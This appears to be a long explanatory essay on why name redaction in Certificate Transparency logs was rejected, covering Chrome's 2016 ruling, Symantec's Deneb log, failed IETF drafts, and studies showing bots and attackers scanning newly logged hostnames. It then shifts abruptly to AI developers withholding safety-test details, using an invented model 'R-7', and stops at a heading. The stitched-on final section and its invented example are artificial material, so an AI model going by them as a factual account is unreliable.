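The simplest arrangement is for customers to tell the CA whether they want domain names hidden. Klieman proposed that CAs log full names by default and let customers ask for less to be logged. Sleevi pointed out that a CA could meet such a rule with a large, bright button for redaction and a tiny link for full logging. Nobody outside the CA could tell what the customer had understood, or whether a customer had been involved at all.

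Ayer wanted domain owners to consent to redaction publicly, through DNS. Owners could already publish a Certification Authority Authorization (CAA) record, which lists the CAs that may issue certificates for a name. Ayer would have added a new kind of entry that allowed CAs to redact any label to the left of the name where it was published. If the owner published it at internal.example.com, a CA could log ?.internal.example.com or ?.?.internal.example.com, but not ?.example.com. Without such an entry, the CA would have to log the full name. Browsers would still require the registered domain to be readable.

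This resolved much of the difficulty over scope, because each owner could choose a depth that suited its staff and contractors. No CA could sign customers up by default. Sleevi was "extremely fond" of the idea, and it attracted more support than any fixed depth did.

The rule is hard to verify later because DNS shows only current records. Suppose the owner publishes the required record on Monday, a CA reads it and issues a redacted certificate on Tuesday, and the owner deletes the record on Friday. A researcher who finds the log entry on Saturday and looks for the record will find nothing, just as if the CA had ignored the rule. If a dishonest CA did ignore the rule, a record published after the certificate was issued could make the CA's log entry look proper. The gap between the CA's check and the researcher's could be much longer than a week, because the industry's rules let a CA rely on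 checks up to 39 months old.

Kane York suggested that the browser look up the record on each visit. That fails for the same reason, and browsers also cannot reliably fetch such records. Tom Ritter proposed that the CA attach a copy of the record to the log entry, along with the digital signatures that the DNSSEC extension adds to DNS. Anyone could then verify the owner's consent years later, but only if the owner had adopted DNSSEC.

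Ayer considered it the plan's greatest drawback that outsiders could not check, but thought this tolerable. A CA would deserve a closer look if far more of its redacted entries lacked a matching record than other CAs' did, and the owner would always know whether it had consented. Sleevi added that outsiders already had to trust CAs to check who controlled a domain, and that in a dispute the CA should have to prove that the record had existed.

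There were practical obstacles too. CAs did not yet have to obey CAA records, and Entrust's published policy allowed it to override them. Bowen noted that many DNS providers, including two of Google's own services, did not support the records. A CA looking for a record also starts at the server's name and works upwards until it finds one, so a department's record would override the company's. Ayer was not much troubled by this last point, because an entry for ?.internal.example.com would at least show the company which administrators to ask.

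### Recourse: what an owner could do about a redacted entry

A consent rule works only if CAs follow it. On 26 April Sleevi asked the list to assume that some CA would eventually break the rule, maliciously or by mistake, and to say what the owner could do then.

A domain owner may find ?.example.com in the log without ever having opted in to redaction. Someone who recently bought a domain may find many redacted entries for certificates that the previous owner properly ordered. A company may have opted in intending only its certificate team to use redaction, and then another department obtained a redacted certificate by placing a file on a web server. In each case, the owner has to get the hidden name from the CA.

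The CA may be unable to produce the original certificate, because intruders issued it or because the CA failed to keep the required records. It may also refuse. Browser makers could threaten to stop trusting the CA, but that would penalise all its other customers over one missing certificate, and some browser makers might not go along. Ben Laurie had suggested that owners could ask for revocation instead. Sleevi replied that most software does not reliably check whether a CA has revoked a certificate, so an attacker could often keep using it.

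A CA that closes is even harder to deal with, because it no longer needs browsers to trust it. The rules could require it to publish all its redacted certificates in full when it closes. But if customers needed secrecy for their security, publication would be a security breach for all of them. The CA could pay another company to answer owners' questions, though it is unclear who would punish the CA if it didn't.

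Changes of ownership create the opposite danger, that the wrong person learns the name. In Sleevi's example, Foo Corp owns example.net and buys Bar Corp, which owns example.com. Foo Corp moves Bar's servers to its own domain, so that internal.corp.example.com becomes internal.corp.example.net, and later lets example.com expire. A stranger registers example.com and asks the CAs for the full versions of its old certificates. As the domain's rightful owner, the stranger receives the old names, which reveal the structure of Foo Corp's current network.

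An attacker need not wait for a domain to expire. One way to prove control of a domain to a CA is to place a file on its website. If the same proof is enough to unredact a certificate, an attacker who breaks into the web server for an hour, or who fraudulently transfers the domain, could obtain all of the company's hidden names, which redaction would have collected in one place.

Stricter tests would keep out some attackers but also some victims. A CA might require a special DNS record that only it uses, and the owner's systems might be unable to create one. That inability may be why the owner believes the certificate is false.

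Under a proposal recorded on Mozilla's page, a certificate's original applicant could object before the CA reveals or revokes the certificate. This would protect Foo Corp. But if the certificate is forged, the original applicant is the attacker, who could object to delay the victim. According to an earlier version of Mozilla's page, if certificates could be revoked without any chance to object, someone who controlled a domain briefly could have all its certificates revoked.

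Ritter answered Sleevi the same evening with a design meant to remove the CA from the process. The owner would publish an encryption key in DNS. The CA would use it to encrypt the hidden labels, then put the encrypted labels in the precertificate, along with a commitment to the original labels. The owner could decrypt the labels and check them against the commitment without anyone's help, even if the CA had refused or gone out of business. An attacker who controlled the domain for an hour would learn nothing without the owner's private key. But owners lose keys, and a new owner of the domain would not have the previous owner's key, as Langley had said of a similar idea. The design also depended on DNSSEC, which Ritter admitted was a lot to ask of a company just for redaction.

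### Whether ordinary certificates need recourse too

Symantec replied that the problem Sleevi had found was real but that redaction did not cause it. An owner can also find an unfamiliar certificate logged with its full name, and may want to know who ordered it and have it revoked. In October 2016 the company took this argument to the CA/Browser Forum, where CAs and browser makers agree on common rules. Andrews (2016), in *Recourse for domain owners who discover unknown certificates issued to their domain*, proposed that the CA first confirm that the person asking controls the domain, then release the details and revoke the certificate on request. Under this proposal, a new owner could have earlier certificates revoked but could not see their details.

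In April, Bowen wanted CAs to give the full version of a redacted certificate to anyone who could prove control of the domain. Bowen later suggested that owners be able to demand revocation but not the full version. This would protect Alice's secrets if a criminal called Mallory took over her domain and asked CAs what they knew about her. Sleevi objected that an honest owner would have to revoke certificates without seeing the full versions. One department might shut down another's critical server because neither knew what the other had ordered.

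Bowen then proposed that the CA pass on a message asking the unknown customer to get in touch, and revoke the certificate if nobody answered. Sleevi thought this reasonable only if the rules required CAs to do it. The proposal is a sensible way to clear up confusion inside a company, but it is less useful against a forger, who can keep using the certificate while ignoring the message.

Kirk Hall of Entrust doubted that new rules were necessary, because CAs already had to begin investigating a complaint within 24 hours and decide whether to revoke. Sleevi replied that this left too much to the CA, which could cite its own privacy policy as a reason to do nothing. Hall also could not recall an owner asking about an unfamiliar certificate during roughly 15 years with four CAs. Andrews could not recall a case either, but said that such requests would probably have gone to someone else and that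 CT made them much more likely. For most of those 15 years, owners had no public log in which to find certificates they had not ordered, so the lack of questions is weak evidence of how many they would ask with one.

Andrews was right that the existing rules gave owners too little help with any certificate, redacted or not. An owner who finds a forged certificate for mail.example.com needs the CA to revoke it, and an uncooperative CA can stall. But the owner already knows which server is at risk. Even if the CA won't help or has closed, the owner can ask the people who run the server whether they ordered the certificate, warn users, and show the evidence to browser makers. If the log shows only ?.example.com, the owner has to get the full name from the CA before doing most of this, and someone has to decide whether the person asking is entitled to it. That decision is risky because the request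 could come from a stranger who registered the domain after it expired, or from an attacker who wants to map the network. Full logging avoids the decision because the name is already public.

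## How browsers and the standards group decided against redaction

The IETF working group could write redaction into the CT standard, the CA/Browser Forum could set rules for the CAs that used it, and each CA could offer it to customers. But only a browser's maker decides which certificates it accepts, and in 2016 Chrome was the only browser checking the logs. Google, which makes Chrome, was the first to decide against redaction, and the other bodies' later actions didn't change the result.

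### Chrome's ruling

On 24 May 2016, nearly eight weeks after opening the discussion on the mailing list, Sleevi (2016) announced Chrome's position in *Name Redaction*. The position was different for the version of CT then in use and the version still in draft.

The version of Certificate Transparency in use did not allow redaction. A precertificate had to match the final certificate, so an entry for ?.example.com committed the CA to issuing a certificate for a server literally named "?", which is not a legal domain name. If a CA put such an entry in a log that Chrome trusted, Chrome would treat the certificate as misissued and might take further action against the CA. If the CA used another log, Chrome would ignore that log's SCTs.

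The draft of the second version described a way to redact names, but Sleevi wrote that a technical method was not enough. Chrome was unlikely to accept redacted entries until somebody had "meaningfully addressed" the concerns from April, including recourse. Sleevi added that Chrome was not rejecting redaction outright and could reconsider if someone found a solution that balanced the needs of CAs, domain owners and the public. Chrome would not recognise certificates that CAs redacted before then.

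One participant asked whether the ruling covered only Extended Validation certificates. Sleevi replied that Chrome applied the same standard to every certificate that needed logging, whether the need arose from the certificate's type, the CA that issued it, or the site operator's choice. Most CAs did not yet have to log ordinary certificates, so the ruling mattered most to Symantec, whose deadline for logging all its certificates was eight days away.

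Richard Salz, who had argued for redaction in April, wrote that it had seemed clear from the outset that "this conclusion was pre-ordained". Sleevi answered, "That does sound too cynical," and suggested looking for ways to address the concerns. Salz replied that he supported redaction but would say no more, to avoid hurting colleagues' feelings. Matt Palmer countered that the outcome had looked certain because redaction had "giant flaws".

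Salz's complaint about the procedure was reasonable, since Chrome set the conditions and would also judge whether anyone had met them, with no deadline and no stated test. But in April Sleevi had proposed a depth at which redaction might work and had welcomed Ayer's plan for recording owners' consent, which suggests he had not already decided against redaction. Nobody had found a good answer to the recourse question by May, which is enough to explain the ruling.

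### Symantec's separate log

Symantec set up a log called Deneb for redacted precertificates anyway and let customers choose whether to use it. Sanjay Modi of Symantec said that customers could monitor the certificates issued for their domains and still keep some information private. Chrome did not trust Deneb, so the worst Symantec seemed to risk was that Chrome would ignore the log's SCTs.

On 3 June Andrew Ayer pointed out that logs check an entry's signature but not who submitted it. One of Symantec's non-compliant precertificates was already in two logs that Chrome trusted, so under the ruling it was evidence of misissuance. Ayer expected Symantec to deny having put it there and asked how anyone could verify the denial.

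Ben Laurie replied that precertificates were normally found only inside CAs. Peter Bowen answered that they were also in the logs, which anyone could download, and that he had copied his own CA's certificates from one log to another several times. Modi agreed that anyone could do the same with Deneb's entries, and said Symantec could not control what people did with them.

Sleevi accepted Ayer's point and admitted that the public wording of the ruling had been less clear than what Chrome had communicated privately. The intention had been for Symantec to make the signatures on its redacted precertificates useless to other logs. Sleevi then described three ways to do it:

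- Deneb could replace the CA's signature with random data before publishing an entry. Other logs would reject a copy, but the SCT would still be valid because it covers the certificate's contents and not the CA's signature. The drawback was that the entry would no longer prove that the CA had approved the certificate.
- Symantec could replace the signature with one from a special "Redaction Key" that it had announced publicly. Monitors could then confirm that Symantec was responsible, while other logs would reject the entry because they didn't recognise the key.
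- Symantec could create a duplicate set of issuing certificates, with the same names as the real ones but different keys, and use it to sign every redacted precertificate. This would not break the CT standard any further, but it exploited a known weakness in how CT logged intermediate certificates. Sleevi called it "somewhat 'gross'".

Bowen suggested signing a new type of file, labelled "RedactedPreCertificate", that nobody could mistake for a certificate. Any of these methods would have let Symantec run Deneb without filling Chrome's trusted logs with irregular entries, but redacted certificates still would not have worked in Chrome.

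Deneb was also hard to audit at first. On 7 June Graham Edgecombe asked for its public key, which a monitor needs to check the log's signed roots. Modi posted a link three days later, but Rob Stradling found only a hash of the key on the page. By 17 June Symantec had added the actual key. Symantec both issued the certificates and ran the log that recorded them, so outside checks mattered more for Deneb than for most logs.

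### The Chase Bank failure

Chrome began enforcing the Symantec rule in version 53, released around the start of September 2016. Visitors to choosemyreward.chase.com, a public website of Chase Bank, then saw a warning that their connection was not private. Ayer traced the error to a redacted certificate. The site had worked in Chrome 52 and still worked in browsers that did not check the logs, so Chase's administrators would have seen nothing wrong when they installed the certificate.

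Redacting the name gained Chase nothing, because its customers had to know the address to use the site. United Airlines had made the same mistake but replaced its certificates with fully logged ones before the stable release of Chrome 53. Ayer found redacted certificates for other websites that were probably public, including some at Amazon, FedEx, Goldman Sachs, Mitsubishi and Siemens.

These companies had to opt in to redaction, because Symantec logged full names by default. Its documentation recommended full names for all public websites and described the redacted option as "Intended only for private internal domains." A later passage warned that certificates with redacted names "may display browser warnings". Ayer thought this inadequate, because the world's most popular browser was certain to display a warning.

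In April, Eric Mill had cited a single agency as evidence for the prediction that IT departments would redact everything. Chase and United were better evidence, because both were large organisations that redacted public names even though the default setting and the instructions favoured leaving them unredacted. But the examples are few, and Ayer did not count the customers who had used redaction properly for internal servers. A blunt warning next to the option might have prevented most of the mistakes.

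Chase's customers were locked out of the website, although Symantec had argued in April that the harm would be limited to the companies that made the choice. Ayer worried that avoidable errors like this would teach people to ignore security warnings.

Some redacted names became public anyway when the full certificates appeared in ordinary logs. Mozilla's summary of the debate links to a list of redacted precertificates on crt.sh, a log search site, and the list included such cases. Public websites are especially exposed to this kind of disclosure because anyone can visit one and submit its certificate to a log.

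### Redaction leaves the main standard

The working group initially kept redaction. The IETF's history of the drafts shows that it was still in a new draft of CT's second version, published three days after Chrome's ruling, and in the July draft. At the end of August, Stradling and Eran Messeri published it as a separate document, a move Ayer attributed partly to Chrome's concerns. The group could then finish the main standard without settling the argument over redaction.

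Anyone may submit a draft to the IETF, but it becomes a working group's project only if the group adopts it. Even if the group had adopted a redaction draft, Chrome would not have had to accept redacted entries. Stradling and Messeri wrote that they expected browsers to set additional conditions.

Around September 2016, Melinda Shore, one of the group's chairs, asked for views on adopting the draft, and people were still arguing in late November. In slides for the November meeting, Messeri reported no agreement on what anyone could implement, with "CAs and Browsers both unhappy". Messeri also blamed vague requirements at the start, and invited people who needed redaction to describe their situations over lunch.

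Tarah Wheeler of Symantec wrote on 16 November that people had "cautiously talked around" the matter for months, and proposed asking experts with no corporate ties for guidance. Bowen (2016), in *Call for adoption*, replied that the group had repeatedly asked for use cases and received some. He asked what guidance Wheeler hoped to get from them, and how it would fit with the IETF's practice of working by rough consensus among participants.

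Four days later, Bowen said he was leaning against adoption, although he had made the best case for private names in the spring. He wrote that the group was about "transparency not translucency", and he thought proof that a certificate was in a log should mean that anyone could review the whole certificate there. Some app makers and website owners could already insist on logged certificates, and Bowen thought this protection would be much less useful if a log entry could leave out the name. He also thought the demand for redaction came mainly from one browser maker's suggestion that it might require logging for all certificates. He considered such a requirement a matter of policy, and he believed the IETF had succeeded by staying out of policy.

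Paul Wouters (2016), replying as a chair of the group, pointed out that Bowen had taken CT's goals from Google's project website. Under its own charter, the group would consider privacy where it affected uses of CT, for example within enterprises. Wouters argued that redaction was clearly within the group's remit if it could influence whether people deployed CT. He added that each log's operator could choose whether to support redaction only if the standard included it.

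Wouters was right about the charter. On deployment, Bowen answered that CT had already spread without redaction, to more than a dozen logs holding over 24.5 million unexpired certificates. Letting logs choose to support redaction, as Wouters wanted, would also have achieved little unless browsers supported it too. Symantec already ran a log that supported redaction, and its customers' certificates still failed in Chrome.

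### The draft expires

The group did not adopt the draft. In March 2017, Stradling told the CA/Browser Forum that he and Messeri meant to keep working on it (*Revised draft agenda for F2F in North Carolina*). He said another call for adoption would not surprise him, but he thought it depended on whether the people who wanted redaction were prepared to "fight for it".

Shore's agenda for the working group's meeting that month described interest in redaction as weak. Jeremy Rowley, who worked for the CA DigiCert, disagreed in *Draft agenda* (2017) and noted that Symantec was still redacting names. He thought people were very interested but "stumped on how to move forward" because their views were so far apart. Two new designs appeared that month, one based on commitments and the other from Bowen and Wheeler. Both dealt with how to hide a name securely, but Chrome had refused because of a different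 problem.

The IETF's July 2017 agenda listed redaction with the note "Proponents Missing In Action", and the IETF put the work on hold, according to its minutes of 19 July. Stradling and Messeri's draft expired two days later.

### The attempt to revive it

On 3 November 2017, Kirk Hall of Entrust announced that Entrust, Secom, Comodo and other CAs would ask the working group to start again. Hall wanted the IETF to specify only the technical method and the CA/Browser Forum to add rules on recourse to its requirements for CAs.

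Hall's outline of those rules would have required any CA that redacted names to publish a procedure for domain owners who found an unexpected entry. The CA would check that the person asking controlled the domain and notify the customer who had ordered the certificate. If that customer objected to releasing the details, or if the owner wanted the certificate revoked, the CA would settle the dispute. This procedure tried to meet Chrome's condition, but it left the decision with the CA, which might itself have issued the certificate improperly, and it gave owners no help if the CA had closed.

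The coalition was also weaker than Hall had made it sound. Hall had said that Stradling, of Comodo, was writing a new draft with Tadahiko Ito of Secom. Three days later, Stradling clarified that Ito had written it and that it covered only the uses that interested Ito. Stradling would resume work on the older draft only after progress on Google's policy concerns, and only if other people volunteered to help.

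Ito's draft, dated 30 October, concerned certificates for large numbers of connected devices, such as surveillance cameras. Ito borrowed its technical section from Stradling and Messeri. Under security considerations, Ito left a reminder to explain how a CA could be sure that the owner controlled the domain.

Ito presented the idea in Singapore on 13 November. According to the IETF's minutes, some people doubted the use case, since public devices belonged on the public system and private ones could use private CAs. The chair then asked whether the IETF should work on redaction. IETF groups often gauge opinion by asking people to hum, and the minutes record "some hums for yes, silence for no."

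Nobody at the meeting opposed the work, but the minutes record that Chrome's CT staff, whose agreement it needed, were absent, and that no browser maker had volunteered to write a related document on how browsers should use the logs. Shore suggested taking redaction back to the CA/Browser Forum, but Bowen had told the Forum in March that it had little to discuss because the debate had mostly moved to the IETF. Each body could reasonably say that part of the problem was the other's responsibility, and neither could require Chrome to accept its decision.

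### The rule in 2026

The IETF published *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, 2021) in December 2021 as an experimental specification, not an internet standard. Both people who wrote the redaction draft were among its editors, but it has no section on redaction and lists leakage of DNS information only as a security consideration. A precertificate's contents must be identical to those of the final certificate, apart from the data that the logs supply, and logs must reject precertificates that break the rules. The specification also omits the method of logging a name-constrained intermediate in place of individual certificates. According to Mozilla's summary, the group removed that method from the main draft along with redaction.

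Chrome uses other formats in any case. DeBlasio (2025), in *Discussion*, describes Chrome's requirements for two kinds of log, one following the original 2013 specification and the other a newer design that monitors read differently. Under Google's current policy, Chrome accepts a publicly trusted certificate only if it has valid SCTs. Chrome makes exceptions for computers whose administrators have changed certain settings, and it stops enforcing the rule if it has been unable to update its list of logs for 70 days. The policy makes no provision for redacted names.

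Browsers other than Chrome now have Certificate Transparency policies too. *Updated Mozilla CT Log Policy* (Wilson, 2025) explains that Mozilla recognises the logs on Chrome's list and directs new log operators to apply through Google, although Mozilla may still disqualify a log itself. Apple enforces its own policy in Safari. SSLMate, Ayer's company, reports that Safari rejected certificates from the CA GoDaddy in May 2025 because GoDaddy had submitted them to the wrong logs. A CA that wanted to bring back redaction would now have to persuade several browser makers, starting with Google.

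Until this year, a customer could still keep a certificate out of the logs and accept that browsers would warn visitors about it. DigiCert (2026) withdrew that option on 1 June, two weeks before Chrome's deadline for CAs to log everything. It tells customers that any certificate needing public trust must be logged, with "No exception." The change covers all its brands, including Thawte, which issued the google.com test precertificate in 2015.

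DigiCert says Chrome's new rule covers final certificates as well as precertificates. If so, the rule defeats every design that hid labels in the precertificate, because all of them depended on keeping the final certificate, which contains the full name, out of the logs.

Engineers from Google, Apple, Cloudflare and Geomys are now working on a replacement for today's certificates. Their draft, *Merkle Tree Certificates* (Benjamin, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026), builds public logging into the certificate itself, so a CA could no longer issue one without logging it. They chose this design partly because the signatures needed to resist quantum computers are so large that they would put a heavy load on the present system. Neither the abstract of the May 2026 draft nor its headings on privacy and transparency mention redaction.

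## What replaced redaction, and what full logging cost

After the browser makers refused redaction, an organisation with a private server name had four choices: buy a wildcard certificate, run its own CA, set its own browsers to skip the logging check, or let the name go public. The choices differ in how much they hide and whom they put at risk.

| Choice | Log entry for secret.example.com | Log entry for top.secret.example.com | Who bears the risk |
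|---|---|---|---|
| Wildcard certificate | \*.example.com | \*.secret.example.com | Users of every server the wildcard covers |
| Private root | None | None | Users of the machines that trust the root |
| Browser setting and an unlogged certificate | None, until June 2026 | None, until June 2026 | Users of the machines with the setting |
| Publication | secret.example.com | top.secret.example.com | The owner, and anyone the name identifies |

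### Hiding a name without redaction

A wildcard is the easiest choice, because any browser accepts it and the owner only has to put the private part of the name in the leftmost label. Its drawback, which Bowen had raised and Entrust also pointed out to its customers, is that the servers share a key. A company could buy several wildcard certificates for \*.example.com, each with its own key, and Mozilla notes that software could tell them apart by serial number. That makes a stolen key easier to replace, but each key still works for all the servers, so the payroll server is only as safe as the worst-protected test machine. Mozilla's summary also suggests using a wildcard while a company tests a product in public before launch, then switching to an ordinary certificate on the day of the announcement, which limits how long the company depends on the wildcard.

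A private root is the top certificate of a CA that only the organisation's own machines trust. Public logs don't accept certificates from such a CA and browsers don't require them to be logged, so this method can hide a whole name, including the registered domain. The main difficulty is getting the root onto every device that needs it, as Bowen had described. Unless the organisation has restricted the root to its own domains, anyone who steals the root's key can also impersonate outside websites to those machines, and no public log would record the false certificates. Sleevi (2016), in *Announcement*, thought that a commercial CA might run a private root more securely than the organisation itself.

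Chrome also lets administrators switch off the logging check for chosen domains. An entry for example.com covers every name under it. The setting works only on machines the organisation manages, so anyone else visiting the server gets a warning. Bowen (2017), in *CT Enforcement logic on Chrome*, complained that Chrome for iPhones did not support the setting and that a large company might have to list thousands of domains. He asked for a way to exempt all certificates from a chosen issuer. Sleevi answered that Chrome had left this out on purpose.

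According to Mozilla's summary, Chrome later announced a limited exemption by issuer, which was part of the reason it postponed the general logging deadline to April 2018. Microsoft now documents an issuer exemption for its Edge browser, and Mozilla's *SecurityEngineering/Certificate Transparency* describes both kinds of exemption for Firefox. Tenable's *Ensure 'Disable Certificate Transparency enforcement for a list of subjectPublicKeyInfo hashes'* reproduces a widely used Chrome security checklist that recommends leaving the issuer exemption off. That is sensible, because with the exemption on, employees' browsers would accept certificates that nobody outside the organization could inspect.

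These settings now do little to keep hostnames secret. They stop a browser from requiring proof of logging, but since June 2026 Chrome has required CAs to log every precertificate, regardless of what the customer's browsers check. An organisation that wants a certificate from a public CA therefore has to use a wildcard or let the full hostname be published.

*Atlas* (2026) is a design for connected devices that keeps certificates public but is meant to make the log less informative. Every device gets its own certificate, and a manufacturer can order extra ones as decoys, since a log entry doesn't show whether anyone uses the certificate. Decoys would make a competitor's estimate of how many devices the manufacturer had shipped less reliable, which redaction could not have done, but the real names would still be in the log.

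### What the published names reveal

The most detailed search for sensitive names came a year after Chrome's general deadline. In *When Certificate Transparency Is Too Transparent*, Roberts and Levin (2019) searched all the domain names in a collection of certificates, including those in the logs, for 10,000 common American surnames and 7,579 given names. They then checked the sites with the most matches by hand.

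Seven websites gave users their own subdomains and certificates, which exposed more than 130,000 usernames. An IBM database service put customers' email addresses into its server names, replacing the "@" and the dots with hyphens, and Roberts and Levin recovered 5,861 of them. Almost half belonged to IBM staff. Names under a Microsoft security service identified more than 4,000 of its customers. The media company Discovery obtained a certificate with "samsungtv" in the name eight months before it released its app for Samsung televisions.

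Klieman of Symantec had argued in 2016 that redaction affected only the organisation that chose it, but publication often affects people who had no say in it. The users of those seven websites did not order the certificates and probably did not know that the logs existed, and their usernames will stay in the logs even if the websites close. Most of the websites could have avoided the problem with a wildcard, because an asterisk can replace a username directly in front of the registered domain. Roberts and Levin thought that the commitment scheme of Eskandarian and colleagues would have hidden most of what they found. It would not have hidden how fast a website was gaining users, which anyone could estimate from the dates of its certificates.

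The logs also help strangers guess names that are not in the logs. In *The Rise of Certificate Transparency and Its Implications on the Internet Ecosystem*, Scheitle, Gasser and colleagues (2018) counted the most common labels under each domain ending. Under .tech, for example, the most common was "git", the name of a tool for managing software code. They put common labels in front of known registered domains to make 210.7 million candidate names, then looked each one up in DNS.

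Some domains return an address for any name, so the researchers also tried a random 16-character label on each domain. The candidates got 80.3 million answers and the random labels got 61.5 million, which left 18.8 million names that appeared to be real. A large public database of DNS names contained only 1.1 million of them. A company can use a private root to keep git.example.tech out of the logs, but if the name is in public DNS, attackers can still guess it by trying labels they have seen in other companies' certificates.

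### How soon bots arrive

To find out who reads the logs, Scheitle and colleagues set up honeypots, servers that exist only to record who contacts them. They obtained certificates for 11 names with random 12-character labels that nobody could have guessed. The first DNS query for each name arrived between 73 and 197 seconds after the log entry, and most of the servers received their first web connection within about two hours. One machine, which the researchers thought was probably malicious, tried 30 different ports (the numbered entry points for a server's services).

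Any server on the internet attracts some scanning, so a honeypot needs a control. Pletinckx, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Certifiably Vulnerable*, ran pairs of servers for 200 days in 2021. One server in each pair had a logged certificate, while the other had a self-signed certificate and appeared in no log. Among servers with ordinary internet addresses, the logged one received web requests from 90 addresses and the unlogged one from 34. The first DNS query arrived after 23 seconds.

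The difference was greater under IPv6, the newer address system, which has too many addresses for anyone to scan them all. There the logged server received about 2,700 packets of data and the unlogged one received none. A log entry exposes an IPv6 server that would otherwise be well hidden. Even so, Pletinckx and colleagues called the extra traffic "fairly mild" and did not think website administrators needed to worry about its volume.

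Kondracki, So and Nikiforakis (2022), in *Uninvited Guests*, tried to find out what the visitors wanted. Over ten weeks they obtained 4,657 certificates for names that contained either a trademark such as PayPal, a term that attackers search for, such as "wp-admin", or just a fruit, vegetable or colour. Every name began with an unguessable label. The servers received 1.5 million web requests from 31,898 addresses. The first request for a name came an average of 5.9 minutes after the certificate, and the fastest came after 12 seconds.

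Most of those addresses visited only the names with trademarks, and many probably belonged to companies looking for phishing sites, which imitate real ones to steal passwords. Only 4.5% of the addresses appeared on lists of known malicious addresses. But Kondracki and colleagues found 105 groups of related requests that were trying to steal data, identify software or exploit flaws. Even if attackers are a small share of visitors, they can cause harm when a new server isn't ready for them.

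Many new servers aren't fully secured when their names appear in the logs. In *Ready or Not, Here I Come*, Kondracki, Ferdman and Nikiforakis sampled 1% of the names that appeared in the logs during ten weeks of 2022 and kept those that were new and had a working website. They scanned each of the 548,238 sites when its name appeared, then again after an hour, a day and a week. During that week, 200,421 sites (37%) became more secure. Of these, 124,307 had at first let anyone on the internet reach sensitive services, such as databases or remote login, and later closed them. The researchers didn't measure break-ins, so the number of sites that attackers entered is unknown. Administrators could avoid much of the danger by securing the server before requesting the certificate.

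More recently, Ravalico, Trevisan and Drago (2025), in *Poster—Reconnaissance via Certificate Transparency Logs*, searched one day of log entries for keywords connected with 27 popular web applications and found more than 96,000 candidate sites. When they visited the sites, the median match rate was 10.9%. An attacker who learns of a flaw in one of those applications could therefore, with little work, get a list of sites of which roughly one in nine runs it.

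### What readable names have caught

Defenders search the same entries. Scheitle and colleagues looked for names that imitated five large services and found about 126,000 potential phishing domains, nearly all copying Apple or PayPal. They used simple text patterns and reviewed the results by eye, so the total may include some harmless sites.

Redaction would have made one of their examples, paypal.com-account-security.money, harder to find. The registered domain is com-account-security.money, and "paypal" is just a label its owner added in front. If CAs could hide everything before the registered domain, the log would show ?.com-account-security.money, and a search for "paypal" would miss it. Ayer's plan to require the domain owner's consent would not have helped, because the owner is the phisher. Redaction would not have hidden the imitation in another example, www-hotmail-login.live, because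 it is part of the registered domain.

Logs have also helped owners catch certificates for their real names. Pletinckx and colleagues recount that in 2016 Facebook found, within an hour, certificates covering several of its subdomains and had them revoked. Facebook was watching the logs closely, which many owners do not do.

### Twelve certificates for 1.1.1.1

Cloudflare, which runs network services for many websites, offers a free DNS service at the internet address 1.1.1.1. Devices connect to it by number, so its certificate has to contain the number as well as a domain name. Between February 2024 and August 2025, a Croatian CA called Fina issued twelve certificates for 1.1.1.1 without Cloudflare's permission. Fina said it had entered the wrong address while testing its systems.

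Although the certificates were in public logs, the first public report that Cloudflare lists came more than 18 months after the first certificate, in a post on the discussion site Hacker News on 1 September 2025. By then Fina had revoked nine of the twelve, some within minutes. One of the other three stayed valid for 102 days. According to Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025), two people then reported the problem through Cloudflare's programme for security flaws, and staff misjudged both reports. Youfu Zhang's *Incident Report* (2025), posted to a public mailing list on 3 September, described the three valid certificates. Cloudflare replied about half an hour after its team saw the message. Microsoft, whose software trusted Fina, blocked the certificates that evening, and Fina revoked them the next morning.

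Cloudflare was better placed than most companies to notice, because it runs logs and offers customers a service that warns them about certificates for their domains. It admitted that the service did not send alerts for IP addresses, that it had not built good enough filters for its own large number of certificates, and that it had left alerts off for some of its domains because they produced too many. In 2016 Sleevi had predicted that owners would stop checking alarms if redacted entries produced too many false ones. Cloudflare had too many alerts even though every name was readable, and redaction would have added entries that it could not easily rule out.

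Paying an outside service to monitor the logs is also only a partial solution. Sun, Lin and colleagues (2024) point out that nothing in CT guarantees that these services work correctly.

The discovery also depended on Fina's decision to log the certificates. Chrome, Firefox and Apple's software did not trust Fina by default, but an attacker could have used an unlogged certificate against some Windows users, because most programs that connect to a DNS service don't check for logging. Cloudflare called the detection "a lucky one". It found no evidence that anyone had misused the certificates, but it could not verify Fina's statement that it had destroyed the private keys.

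Within two days of Zhang's message, readers of the logs had also pointed out a Fina certificate for 2.2.2.2, an address assigned to Oracle, and others for private network addresses and for names containing spaces. Outsiders had exposed Symantec's test certificates in much the same way in 2015. The readers who found the Fina certificates had no list of the certificates that Cloudflare or Oracle had ordered, but they could see that a Croatian test certificate should not name 1.1.1.1. They could not have seen this if the log entry had hidden the address, as Bowen and Wheeler's 2017 design would have allowed.

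### Whether the evidence supports Chrome's choice

The studies show that full logging reduced confidentiality more than its supporters suggested in 2016. In the IPv6 experiment, the server that stayed out of the logs received no visitors, although supporters had argued that server names leak anyway. Companies that wanted to hide their network layout therefore had real confidentiality to lose.

Redaction would have prevented only part of the harm, however. It would not have hidden a new website at its own registered domain, and it would have hidden other names only if somebody had requested it. The websites that published 130,000 usernames had not used wildcards, which were already available, so they would probably not have requested redaction either. CAs could have protected them by redacting every name by default, but then nobody could have searched the logs for "paypal", and every domain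 owner would have needed a CA's help to read redacted entries.

On balance, the evidence supports Chrome's decision, mainly because outsiders have repeatedly found bad certificates that the responsible companies missed. The decision most hurt organisations that need long private names to work on devices they don't control. They can't use a private root, and a wildcard would hide only the first label.

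The largest gap in the evidence concerns wildcard certificates. Bowen had predicted that owners would buy them because they could not redact names, but none of these studies counted how many did so for that reason. A honeypot also can't detect the damage from a stolen key.

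## Why AI developers withhold evaluation details, and what the law lets them withhold

AI developers have four main reasons for leaving details of their safety tests out of public documents: the details could help someone cause harm, be trade secrets, spoil the test if published, or reveal a weakness in the developer's security. Developers sometimes combine these reasons, as in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025, which let the company redact or summarise its published results to protect intellectual property or safety. But each reason covers different information, as the invented log entry for the model R-7 shows.

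| Reason for withholding | What it could cover in the R-7 entry |
|---|---|
| The details would help someone cause harm | The text of the 120 questions and their answers |
| They are trade secrets | The test method, plus the model identifier and score until release |
| Publishing them would spoil the test | The text of the questions and answers |
| They would reveal a weakness in security | The reviewer's reason for dissenting |

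Once R-7 is on sale, none of the four is a good reason to hide the date, the framework rule, the score, the decision or the approver. Those fields are enough to check whether the developer followed its own rule, provided the score is accurate.

### Details that could help someone cause harm

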